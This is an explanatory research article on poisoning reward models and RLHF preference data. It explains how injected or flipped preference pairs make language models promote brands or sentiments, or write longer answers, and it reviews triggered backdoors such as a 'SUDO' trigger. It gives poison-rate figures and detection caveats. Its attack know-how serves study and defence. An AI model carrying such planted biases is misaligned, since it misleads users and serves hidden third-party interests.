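# Poisoning Reward Models to Promote Entities, Sentiments or Longer Answers

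## How preference data shape a reward model, and what an attacker can change

Reward model poisoning is an attack on the stage of training in which a language model learns which answers people like. Developers collect comparisons between answers, use them to train a reward model that scores answers, and then tune the language model to earn high scores. An attacker who corrupts some of the comparisons can change the scores, and so lead the language model to mention a soft drink more often, criticize a company more harshly, or write longer replies. Even without an attacker, a reward model can learn a quirk, a systematic preference that nobody intended, if the comparisons happen to favor one kind of answer.

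*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model already trained on a large amount of text learns to imitate good answers to prompts. The second step trains a reward model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, with a label that shows which answer is preferred (the chosen one) and which is rejected. Given a prompt and an answer, the trained reward model returns one number. In the third step, the fine-tuned language model, now called the policy, learns to write answers that get high numbers.

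Developers often use the same public dataset for both early steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the language model learns to imitate the chosen answers, and in reward model training, the reward model learns to score those answers above the rejected ones. A poisoned dataset can therefore affect both steps.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models nearly always rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning wins and losses into ratings. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it gives the probability that a person prefers the chosen one as

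$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of 3.9 points about 98%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big).$$

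Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order add a lot to this sum, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing, so training adjusts the scores of misranked pairs most. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would not change it.

The loss has no term for who made a comparison or why. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook treatment, lists the formula's assumptions, which it says often fail in practice: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and the pairs are independent. A thousand pairs from one attacker severely violate independence, but the loss still counts them as a thousand separate opinions.

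### From scores to answers

Best-of-N training is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns to imitate the top-scoring one. Baumgärtner and colleagues used 32 answers per prompt and repeated the cycle three times. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers name some brand and the reward model always ranks those answers first. The chance that at least one of 32 answers names the brand is $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or about 28%. A policy that copied its new training data exactly would name the brand in about 28% of its answers after one round and in nearly all of them after two. If the policy never named the brand to begin with, the reward model would have no such answers to select.

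PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the policy in small steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, write its objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ drifts away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the fine-tuned model. Without it, the policy tends to end up producing nonsense. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) restates the optimal solution, in which the policy gives each answer its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reward model gives a bonus of $w$ points for naming a brand, the odds of an answer with the brand against an otherwise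 equal answer without it rise by a factor of $e^{w/\beta}$. A planted bias therefore has a larger effect when the penalty is weak (small $\beta$).

DPO (direct preference optimization) inverts that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the prompt term, since both answers share it. The loss then depends on the policy alone, so developers can train the policy on the preference pairs without building a reward model. In theory, this has the same optimum as training a reward model and then optimizing the policy against it. For an attacker, DPO removes an intermediate stage, because each corrupted pair directly affects the model that writes the answers.

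With a separate reward model, the bias in the scores and the bias in the policy's answers are separate quantities. The inheritance is how much of the bias in the scores appears in the answers. It depends on how often the policy already produced the favoured kind of answer, how many answers it samples, and how strong the penalty is.

### What an attacker can change

Pair injection, the addition of newly written preference pairs to a dataset, gives an attacker the most freedom because they write the preferred answer and choose the rejected one. Baumgärtner and colleagues assume an attacker who can slip pairs into a public dataset but has no control over how developers use it afterwards.

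Label flipping is a narrower attack, in which the attacker can only swap which answer in an existing pair counts as preferred, as a dishonest annotator could. Kusaka and colleagues call this arguably the most realistic threat. If none of the existing answers names the brand, no choice of flips will promote it. Honest mistakes also produce wrong labels, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out, but they are scattered across the dataset, whereas an attacker can choose which labels to flip.

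An attacker who rates a chatbot's answers as an ordinary user has even less control, because the system writes the answers and the ratings matter only if the operator uses them as training data. But this attacker doesn't need access to any dataset.

An attacker can have three kinds of goal. The first is to make the policy mention a target entity (a brand, person, group or topic). The second is to make it take a stance on that entity, which is harder to specify because the reward model has to score praise of the entity above silence and silence above criticism, or the reverse. Marketing teams have an obvious motive for both. The third is to make answers longer. Wang and colleagues chose this goal because providers commonly charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), so longer answers cost more.

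None of these needs a trigger, a word or phrase in the prompt that switches on a planted behaviour, though much of the earlier work on poisoned preferences used one. Wang and colleagues describe an attack by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr in which ending a prompt with the word "SUDO" makes the model give harmful answers. They also tested a version of their own length attack that applies only to questions beginning with "How". A triggered attack is meant to go unnoticed on ordinary prompts, and it succeeds if the model behaves very differently with the trigger than without it. An untriggered bias shows in everyday answers, where anyone who thinks to count brand names can find it, and it has to outweigh the effect of clean data on the same prompts.

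### Poison rates and their denominators

A poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of a dataset, and the choice of dataset can change the figure several-fold. Baumgärtner and colleagues attacked two public collections. SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) has 349,000 training pairs on 39,000 prompts, derived from Reddit votes. The helpfulness part of HH-RLHF has 44,000 pairs of an assistant's replies. Their main runs used the following poison rates.

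| Dataset | Poisoned preference pairs | Share of preference pairs | Poisoned answers for fine-tuning | Share of fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 3,500 | 1% | 2,000 | 5.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 2,000 | 4.6% | 1,000 | 2.3% |

Poisoned examples made up a far larger share of the preference pairs in HH-RLHF than in SHP, but a larger share of the fine-tuning data in SHP. Quoting "about 5%" for both datasets compares two different stages of training.

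An attack's success may also depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that makes them write gibberish. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. It did not work with 100. They found a similar result for supervised fine-tuning but did not test preference pairs. Still, their results are a reason not to rely on a low percentage alone as reassurance.

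### A toy example: a rare feature and a contested one

The numbers in this example are invented. Let the reward depend on a single yes/no feature of an answer: $w$ points if the answer has the feature, zero if it lacks it. When both answers in a pair have the feature, or neither does, their scores are equal. The predicted chance of winning is then 50% whatever $w$ may be, and the pair has no influence on $w$. All the information comes from pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. If the answer with the feature wins a share $p$ of those pairs, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(w) = p$, that is, at

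$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

the log-odds of winning. This is ordinary logistic regression. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the idea of building ratings from features back to 1973, and it is in current use: *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) fits such a model to votes in a French chatbot arena, with differences in formatting and other aspects of presentation as the features.

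Suppose a dataset has 44,000 clean pairs and the feature is "names the brand". Few answers name it, so only 40 pairs contain one answer with the brand and one without. The answer with the brand wins half of these, so the clean weight is zero. An attacker then injects 1,000 pairs in which an answer with the brand beats one without it. Answers with the brand now win 1,020 of the 1,040 pairs that differ, or 98%, and the weight rises to about 3.9.

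Now suppose the feature is "is the longer answer", every pair differs in it, and the longer answer wins 42% of the time. The clean weight is about −0.32, a mild preference for brevity. An attacker flips 5% of all labels, choosing only pairs that the longer answer had lost. This corrupts 2,200 pairs, more than twice as many as in the brand attack. The longer answer now wins 47% of the time, and the weight rises only to −0.12.

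| Case | Pairs that differ in the feature | Share won by the feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand, clean | 40 | 50% | 0 |
| Brand, 1,000 pairs injected | 1,040 | 98% | 3.93 |
| Length, clean | 44,000 | 42% | −0.32 |
| Length, 1,000 pairs injected | 45,000 | 43% | −0.27 |
| Length, 5% of labels flipped | 44,000 | 47% | −0.12 |

The fourth row attacks length with the same method and number of poisoned pairs as the brand attack, and the change is barely visible, so flipping is not why the length attack is weak. If anything, flipping is the stronger method, since each flip removes a clean loss and adds a win. Poisoned pairs compete only with the clean pairs that vary in the same feature, and there are 40 of these for the brand but 44,000 for length. The attacker would have to flip 56% of all labels to give length the weight that the brand got from 1,000 poisoned pairs.

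*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a more general statement for a simplified form of DPO in which the policy depends on a weighted sum of features. Flipping a label shifts the gradient of the loss, which determines how training changes the weights, by a fixed vector proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. A similar identity holds for reward models that are linear in their features. A flip therefore doesn't change the gradient along a feature that the two answers share, and the change is larger the more they differ. In the toy example, flipping a length label shifts the gradient exactly as much as flipping a brand label would, but the number of clean pairs that counteract the flips differs.

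Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many injected pairs are enough to force a chosen policy on a learner. This number grows in proportion to the clean dataset. Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that an attacker needs that many pairs. This seems too strong for RLHF, because the paper's RLHF theorems give upper bounds, and fewer pairs may be enough. In the toy example, adding another million clean pairs that never mention the brand would leave the brand's weight at 3.9.

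Triggers also appeal to attackers partly because they are rare. A string such as "SUDO" hardly occurs in clean prompts, so almost no clean pairs offset the effect of the poisoned ones. A brand name can be nearly as rare, without any need for a secret word. If a vendor's annotators happened to like the brand, 1,000 of their pairs would produce the same weight without any malice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for finding such leanings in a dataset. It distinguishes the features that differ within pairs, and so could influence a model, from those that are actually associated with the preferred response.

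Experiments on real data roughly match both results from the toy model. When Baumgärtner and colleagues added 1,000 pairs promoting an entity to the 44,000 pairs of HH-RLHF, the reward model preferred the answer with the entity to the original chosen answer 99.6% of the time, while its accuracy on clean pairs hardly changed. The toy model also predicts this small change, because only 40 of the 44,000 clean pairs involve the brand. Wang and colleagues' clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs. Flipping a random 5% of training pairs to favour the longer answer raised this to 46.1%, and choosing the pairs with the largest length gaps instead, with a filter to protect quality, raised it to 50.2%. A yes/no feature cannot represent the gain from choosing pairs this way, but Yang and colleagues' identity explains its direction.

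The toy model leaves out a good deal, including the amount of evidence behind a weight. An attacker who flipped 19 of the 20 pairs that the brand had lost would get a weight of 3.7, nearly as much as from 1,000 injected pairs, because the formula depends only on proportions. Actual training responds less to rare features. Adding a standard penalty on large weights (half the squared weight, added to the summed loss) cuts the 19-flip weight to 2.4 and leaves the other at 3.8. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) shows the effect on real ratings. Its regression, which used a related kind of penalty, gave no weight to the types of error found in under 1% of outputs.

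Features also overlap. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear preference model with 50 named features to SHP and gives "is longer and more detailed" a weight of 0.170 and "provides minimal detail and context" a weight of −0.172. The two weights plausibly reflect the same underlying preference, and neither means much alone. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs and found the effects of two kinds of agreement with the user so hard to separate that the individual estimates may be unreliable. An attacker who promotes a brand with wordy answers also promotes wordiness. In the HH-RLHF attack, always choosing the longer answer would have picked the poisoned one over the original chosen one about 77% of the time.

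The explanation so far leaves out answer quality. Baumgärtner and colleagues wrote their poisoned answers to resemble good ones and set most of them against answers that people had rejected. Quality alone can explain some of those wins, so a reward model that recognises quality could in principle learn little about the brand from them. The 99.6% figure suggests that their model did learn about the brand.

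A reward model is a large neural network, typically a language model with a linear layer on top that converts an internal representation of the answer into a score. If developers freeze the representation and train only that layer, the toy example's logic still applies, but with thousands of features instead of one. If they train everything, which Kusaka and colleagues treat as a separate case, the features also change during training. For DPO with general models, Yang and colleagues find that the effect of a flipped label on training then depends on the model's current state. Such a network can also learn patterns that a single weight cannot express, such as rewarding mentions of the brand only in answers about drinks, or rewarding mentions of its competitors too.

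## Promoting a named entity with a chosen sentiment

The toy model suggests that a rarely mentioned brand is easy to promote, but most attackers would also care what the answers say about it. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested whether poisoned pairs can control both whether an entity is mentioned and the sentiment of the mention. They chose six entities (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) and tried to promote positive and negative mentions of each on two datasets, SHP and HH-RLHF, for a total of 24 attacks. The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, and the reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, with 3 billion. An earlier attack, AutoPoison, from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), promoted McDonald's by replacing answers in fine-tuning data, without a reward model.

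### Three kinds of poisoned pair

To write the poisoned answers, Baumgärtner and colleagues picked random prompts from each dataset and gave PaLM 2, another Google language model, the original chosen answer. They asked for a similar answer by someone with a positive (or negative) view of the entity, and discarded any that left out the entity or were more than 1.5 times as long as the original. In one HH-RLHF prompt, a user asks about preventing wrinkles. The positive version repeats the original advice and adds that Coca Cola has been preventing thirst for over 130 years, while the negative version adds that Coca Cola makes people look older.

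The wanted answer is the version in the attacker's chosen sentiment, and the contrast answer is the version in the opposite sentiment. The attack combines them with answers already in the dataset.

| Marked as preferred | Marked as rejected | Pairs in SHP | Pairs in HH-RLHF | Lesson for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted answer | Original rejected answer | 2,000 | 1,000 | Naming the entity is good |
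| Wanted answer | Contrast answer | 750 | 500 | The chosen sentiment is better than the opposite one |
| Original rejected answer | Contrast answer | 750 | 500 | Silence is better than the wrong sentiment |

The last two rows contain contrastive pairs. When a wanted answer is paired with a contrast answer, both name the entity and derive from the same good answer, so they differ mainly in sentiment. Ranking an original rejected answer above a contrast answer is harder to learn, because the rejected answer is usually worse. A clean reward model trained on SHP scored the contrast answer higher about 80% of the time.

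The wanted answers also went into the fine-tuning data, so the policy was trained to write about the entity before the reward model scored any of its answers. They made up 5.1% of the fine-tuning data for SHP and 2.3% for HH-RLHF, compared with 1% and 4.6% of the preference pairs.

### What the reward models learned

The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which a reward model scored the first answer higher, averaged over the six entities and both sentiments.

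| Comparison | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chosen over original rejected | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Wanted over original chosen | 22.2 | 87.8 | 64.7 | 89.8 |
| Wanted over contrast | 49.7 | 91.9 | 49.3 | 91.7 |
| Original chosen over contrast | 77.8 | 78.7 | 35.3 | 70.9 |

Accuracy on clean pairs did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the poisoning. The second row is the strongest evidence of a planted preference. In training, wanted answers and original chosen answers had both appeared as winners but had never been paired with each other. The poisoned models still favoured the wanted answer nearly nine times in ten.

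The poisoned models reach almost the same figure on both datasets, but the clean models start far apart. On HH-RLHF the attack reversed the clean model's preference, a gain of 66 percentage points. On SHP the clean model already favoured the wanted answers and the attack added 25 points, so the final 90% alone would overstate the attack's effect. Percentage gains shrink near 100%, but the rise is also larger on HH-RLHF in log-odds, at about 3.2 compared with 1.6 on SHP. The clean SHP model preferred PaLM 2's answers whether they praised the entity (62%) or criticized it (67%), so something about PaLM 2's writing style probably scored well. Length explains little of this, since the wanted answer was longer in only 57% of pairs.

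The attack affected the SHP model less, and it is unclear why. SHP had a lower poison rate but more poisoned pairs, and the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answer lengths.

In the toy model, the effects were this large because few clean pairs mention any given brand, and this seems to be true of newer datasets too. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) searched 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3, an open language model, for requests for product advice in 26 categories. The brand that the finished model tends to recommend appeared first in three of the chosen answers and one of the rejected ones. The search covered only explicit requests for advice, so brands may well appear elsewhere in the data, but an attacker who injected a thousand pairs about a soft drink would find few pairs like these to counteract them.

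### The price of controlling sentiment

Contrastive pairs count toward the limited number of pairs an attacker can inject. Baumgärtner and colleagues also trained reward models with fewer poisoned pairs or with no contrastive pairs.

| Dataset and poisoned pairs | Share that are contrastive | Wanted over original chosen | Wanted over contrast | Original chosen over contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
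| HH-RLHF, 1,000 | none | 99.6% | 61.5% | 0.6% |
| HH-RLHF, 1,000 | half | 86.2% | 57.5% | 20.6% |
| HH-RLHF, 2,000 | half | 87.8% | 91.9% | 78.7% |
| SHP, 2,000 | none | 98.1% | 55.9% | 2.0% |
| SHP, 2,000 | half | 78.7% | 83.8% | 61.0% |
| SHP, 3,500 | 43% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 70.9% |

Without contrastive pairs, the attack produces a reward model that strongly rewards the name and hardly distinguishes praise from criticism. The poisoned data mentioned the entity only in the wanted sentiment, but nothing in them penalized the opposite one. On HH-RLHF, the poisoned model scored an answer with the wrong sentiment above the original chosen answer 99.4% of the time, while the clean model preferred the original answer in 78% of these comparisons. So on this dataset, the contrastive pairs mostly kept the rest of the attack from removing the clean model's existing aversion to wrong-sentiment answers.

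Halving the number of contrastive pairs can make the attack backfire. With 1,000 poisoned pairs on HH-RLHF and negative sentiment as the target, the reward model preferred critical mentions to the original chosen answers 85% of the time. But in direct comparisons it preferred praise to criticism 65% of the time, the same as the clean model. An attacker using this dataset to smear a company would have trained the reward model to favor mentions of the company, especially flattering ones. Doubling the number of pairs fixed the problem. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained no policies against these reward models, so it is unknown how much this would affect a policy's answers.

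Using a smaller reward model did not reliably help either. FLAN-T5 Large, from the same family, learned the SHP attack as well as the 3-billion-parameter version did. On HH-RLHF it learned positive promotion almost as well, but it scored negative wanted answers above the original chosen ones only 54% of the time.

### The name, or the kind of sentence around it

A reward model could learn to reward advertising copy in general, or any mention of a soft drink, rather than Coca Cola specifically. To test this, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each entity in the wanted answers with a similar one (such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, BP for Shell or Merck for Pfizer) and compared the edited answers with the original chosen ones. With the entities replaced, the preference for the wanted answers fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on HH-RLHF and from 89.8% to 75.4% on SHP. They conclude that the reward models are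 sensitive to the entity itself.

Even so, the remaining preference is large. The test has no clean baseline for the swapped answers, but if clean models would treat them like the unswapped ones, about 63% of the attack's gain on HH-RLHF carried over to the substitute, and about 43% on SHP. The carry-over varied widely between entities. After an attack to promote Coca Cola on HH-RLHF, the reward model preferred praise of Pepsi to the original chosen answer 86% of the time, against 97% for Coca Cola, so an attack meant to promote one brand might also promote its main competitor. The attack promoting refugees carried over almost completely to "migrants" (91% against 95%), while the one for Antifa dropped from 94% to 56% when the name changed to FARC, the Colombian guerrilla group.

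Baumgärtner and colleagues also asked whether a developer could spot the poisoned answers. They measured each wanted answer's similarity to the chosen answer it came from, in meaning (by comparing numerical representations of the texts) and in wording (by counting shared sequences of words). Both similarities were high, so they infer that anomaly detection or clustering would not easily filter out the poison.

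The same appendix compares the overall word frequencies of groups of answers using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence between chosen and rejected answers is 0.15 on HH-RLHF and 0.11 on SHP, but between chosen and poisoned answers it is 0.27 and 0.32. The poisoned answers therefore stand out as a group, even though each one looks ordinary beside its source. This is unsurprising, since all 2,000 pairs added to HH-RLHF name the same entity. Someone who counted proper names would find that entity in at least one pair in 23, without having to judge whether any single answer was suspicious.

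### How much the policy inherited

After fine-tuning, the policy went through three rounds of Best-of-N training. Baumgärtner and colleagues count an attack as successful if the share of answers the attacker wants rises over the rounds and reaches at least 10% by the end. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded, including 11 of the 12 that promoted an entity positively and 7 of the 12 that did so negatively.

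The table shows nine of the 24. The second column gives the reward model's preference for wanted answers over the original chosen ones. The remaining columns give the share of test prompts for which the highest-scoring of the policy's 32 answers named the entity with the chosen sentiment.

| Attack | Reward model's preference | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
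| Coca Cola, positive, HH-RLHF | 97.0% | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Refugees, positive, HH-RLHF | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Planned Parenthood, negative, HH-RLHF | 91.9% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Coca Cola, negative, HH-RLHF | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Pfizer, negative, HH-RLHF | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Shell, positive, SHP | 88.0% | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
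| Refugees, positive, SHP | 91.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Coca Cola, positive, SHP | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Shell, negative, SHP | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

All six positive attacks on HH-RLHF ended above 99%. On SHP, three of the six passed 95%, and the one promoting Shell came close. *Best-of-Venom* reports four above 95%, which is correct if mentions of Shell in any sentiment count. Averaged over entities, positive attacks reached 99.8% on HH-RLHF and 71% on SHP, while negative ones reached 33% and 13%.

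These figures describe answers that the poisoned reward model picked from 32 candidates, whereas a chatbot user normally gets a single answer. The round 2 column is probably a better guide to single answers at the end of training, because the final policy learned to imitate answers selected this way. For Coca Cola on HH-RLHF, the two columns hardly differ. For negative mentions of Planned Parenthood, the final policy might produce the kind of answer the attacker wants closer to 43% of the time than 75%.

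Negative sentiment was harder to promote than positive sentiment, for different reasons on each dataset. On HH-RLHF, the reward models learned the negative preference less well. They favoured negative wanted answers over the original chosen ones 80% of the time, compared with 95% for positive ones. On SHP, the reward models were nearly as biased towards criticism as towards praise (88.5% and 91.2%), but the policies picked up much less of the bias towards criticism. Before the first round of Best-of-N training, the top-scored answer already contained criticism for only 6% of prompts, compared with 19% for praise, even though the fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of each. FLAN-T5 may have been worse at imitating criticism, or its critical answers may have scored lower than those PaLM 2 wrote.

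PaLM 2 also classified the sentiment of the policies' answers, with some error. In a manual check, it was right 90% of the time overall but only 80% for the negative attacks on HH-RLHF. At the end of the Planned Parenthood attack, 99.8% of top-scored answers named the organisation and 75.2% counted as negative. PaLM 2 may have misclassified some critical answers, but others probably did name the organisation without criticising it, which the attacker did not want.

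### Two thresholds, and how selection works

Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude from these results that an attack can succeed only if the reward model prefers wanted answers to the original chosen ones at least 82.8% of the time. They also found that every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned policy named the entity in the chosen sentiment in more than 5.3% of its samples.

The second threshold makes sense because Best-of-N training can select only from answers the policy generates. In the earlier example, a policy that named a brand in 1% of its answers had about a 28% chance of naming it at least once in 32 answers. At 5.3%, the chance is $1-0.947^{32}$, or about 82%. The reward model can then select an answer that names the brand on most prompts, so the next round starts from a policy trained on many more such answers.

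The 5.3% is probably a share of top-scored answers, though, not of single samples. It matches the figure for negative mentions of Shell on SHP after fine-tuning, which comes from a set of results for top-scored answers. Some of those results are also too high for single samples. For example, 31% of answers praised Shell after fine-tuning on data in which 5.1% of answers mentioned it. If the reward model always picked an answer with the entity when one was available, a 5.3% share of top-scored answers would require a rate of only 0.17% per sample, or about one answer in 600. The single-sample rate behind the threshold is probably between 0.17% and 5.3%. The calculation above therefore explains how selection works, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs a policy that mentions the entity in one answer out of 20.

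All 12 attacks that started above 5.3% succeeded, but starting above it was not necessary. Six of the 12 that started at or below 5.3% also succeeded, including the refugee attack on HH-RLHF, which began at 3.1% and ended at 99.7%.

Nearly all successful attacks met the reward-model threshold, but meeting it did not guarantee success. Seventeen of the 18 successful attacks met it. The exception was negative promotion of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF, which narrowly passed the 10% mark with a reward-model preference of 71.4%. Three of the six failures also met the threshold. Positive promotion of Coca Cola on SHP had a preference of 94.0%, among the highest on that dataset, but affected only 6.1% of prompts.

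Part of the reason may be that winning one comparison is much easier than coming first out of 32. Suppose the scores of ordinary answers follow a bell curve, and naming the entity raises an answer's score by a fixed amount. If that amount is enough to win 82.8% of one-on-one comparisons, a single answer naming the entity would beat 31 ordinary ones only about a quarter of the time. If it is enough to win 94%, the answer would come first about 55% of the time. The test comparisons also used PaLM 2's writing, whereas FLAN-T5 wrote the candidates in training, which could be clumsier. Neither point fully explains why Coca Cola failed on SHP while Pfizer, with nearly the same reward-model preference (94.6%), ended at 99.5%.

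A strong learned preference can also fail to show up in a model's answers when there is no separate reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports this for two models trained with DPO. Both ranked the poisoned pairs as the attacker wanted about 99% of the time, but one produced the desired response in only 30% of its outputs and the other in only 7%.

### Would poisoning one stage be enough?

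Baumgärtner and colleagues use the thresholds to predict what an attacker with access to only one stage could do. Someone who could poison only the reward model would probably need an entity that the clean policy already names often enough, such as a very common one. Someone who could poison only the fine-tuning data would need a reward model that happened to favour the entity. They therefore propose, as a defence, getting the reward model's training data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

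The evidence for this is indirect, because every policy in the main experiments came from a poisoned fine-tuning set and a poisoned reward model. One experiment approximated an attack on fine-tuning alone by using a clean reward model to rank answers from the fully poisoned policies. The clean model selected few answers that named the entity after fine-tuning or the first round, and began to select them only once most of the candidates named it. No policy was trained on these selections, which would have made later rounds start from a policy with fewer mentions, so the comparison may understate how well a clean reward model protects the policy over several rounds. No run poisoned only the reward model, which is the case the 5.3% prediction is about.

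*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and includes the missing conditions, though for a different kind of attack. Sanderson and colleagues planted a trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2% of the refusals, or 0.4% of the whole fine-tuning set), and the triggered models then complied more than 90% of the time. PPO with a clean reward model brought compliance back to nearly zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs while leaving the fine-tuning data clean also had almost no effect. When both were poisoned, the attack worked on all but the smallest model.

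This agrees with the claim that neither stage of the attack works without the other, and with the reason for it. A policy trained to refuse harmful requests almost never complies, so a poisoned reward model has almost nothing to reinforce until the fine-tuning data supply some examples. But such a policy is close to a worst case for an attacker who can poison only the reward model. Ordinary policies occasionally mention Coca Cola and refugees, and nobody seems to have tested whether a poisoned reward model can reinforce those mentions without poisoned fine-tuning data.

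*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows another weakness in the proposed defence. Without injecting any preference pairs, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good answer that included the word "AI" or a poor answer without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. In 41% of the pairs, the chosen answer contained "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%.

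When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time, because the labels recorded only which answers were better, not why. PPO against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, with no further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues also used the same procedure with best-of-N selection to increase promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike.

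They then replaced their reward model with independent ones that had no bias towards the word, and selection still increased its frequency. A clean reward model scores good answers higher, and the attacker had made sure that the answers containing the word were the better ones. When they made answers with and without the word equally good, the effect disappeared. Separate data sources therefore protect a developer only if answers that promote the entity are no better than the alternatives. That seems to have been true of Baumgärtner and colleagues' policies, whose mentions of Coca Cola were mostly irrelevant additions, but a careful attacker could attach the brand to the best answers in the fine-tuning set.

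The 82.8% threshold is not a reliable guide outside its own experiment. A weaker reward-model preference, 76.9%, led to complete inheritance under PPO, starting from a policy that already used the word in a fifth of its answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only one set of answer pairs was matched for content, but a developer should not take a measured preference of 75% as safe.

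### Newer models

*Best-of-Venom* appeared in 2024 and tested one policy model and one training method. Its policy and reward model date from 2022. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly, and they take the steady rise in reward during training as a sign that PPO would be vulnerable too. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have directly replicated the work on models from 2025 or 2026, using injected pairs that promote an entity, a separately trained reward model and a policy trained against it.

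Hahm and colleagues produce the most similar outcome, a reward model and a policy that favour a brand, but the bias enters through the policy's own answers. The method of Sanderson and colleagues is closer, but they plant a triggered behaviour. Other recent work promotes entities through fine-tuning data alone. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) planted advertisements for a fictitious company, Gibble, in a teacher model's fine-tuning data and passed them on to student models that learned from its answers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave GPT-4.1 and several open models a positive attitude to targets such as the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan. Current models can therefore probably pick up such a bias, but these results don't show how much of it would survive later training against a clean reward model. In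 Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, such training removed a planted behaviour almost entirely.

### Too many mentions

The successful attacks were often too obvious to be useful. After three rounds, some policies named the entity in practically every answer, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it. If a chatbot mentioned Coca Cola in 99.9% of its answers, its developers would notice as soon as they looked at the outputs, whatever its accuracy on clean pairs.

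This happened because Baumgärtner and colleagues attached the entity to randomly chosen prompts. The reward model learned from these poisoned pairs to score a response higher for mentioning the entity, whatever the prompt, so each round of Best-of-N training spread the mentions to more prompts. A developer could limit the damage by stopping after one round, when Coca Cola was at 55%, but the attacker has no control over the number of rounds.

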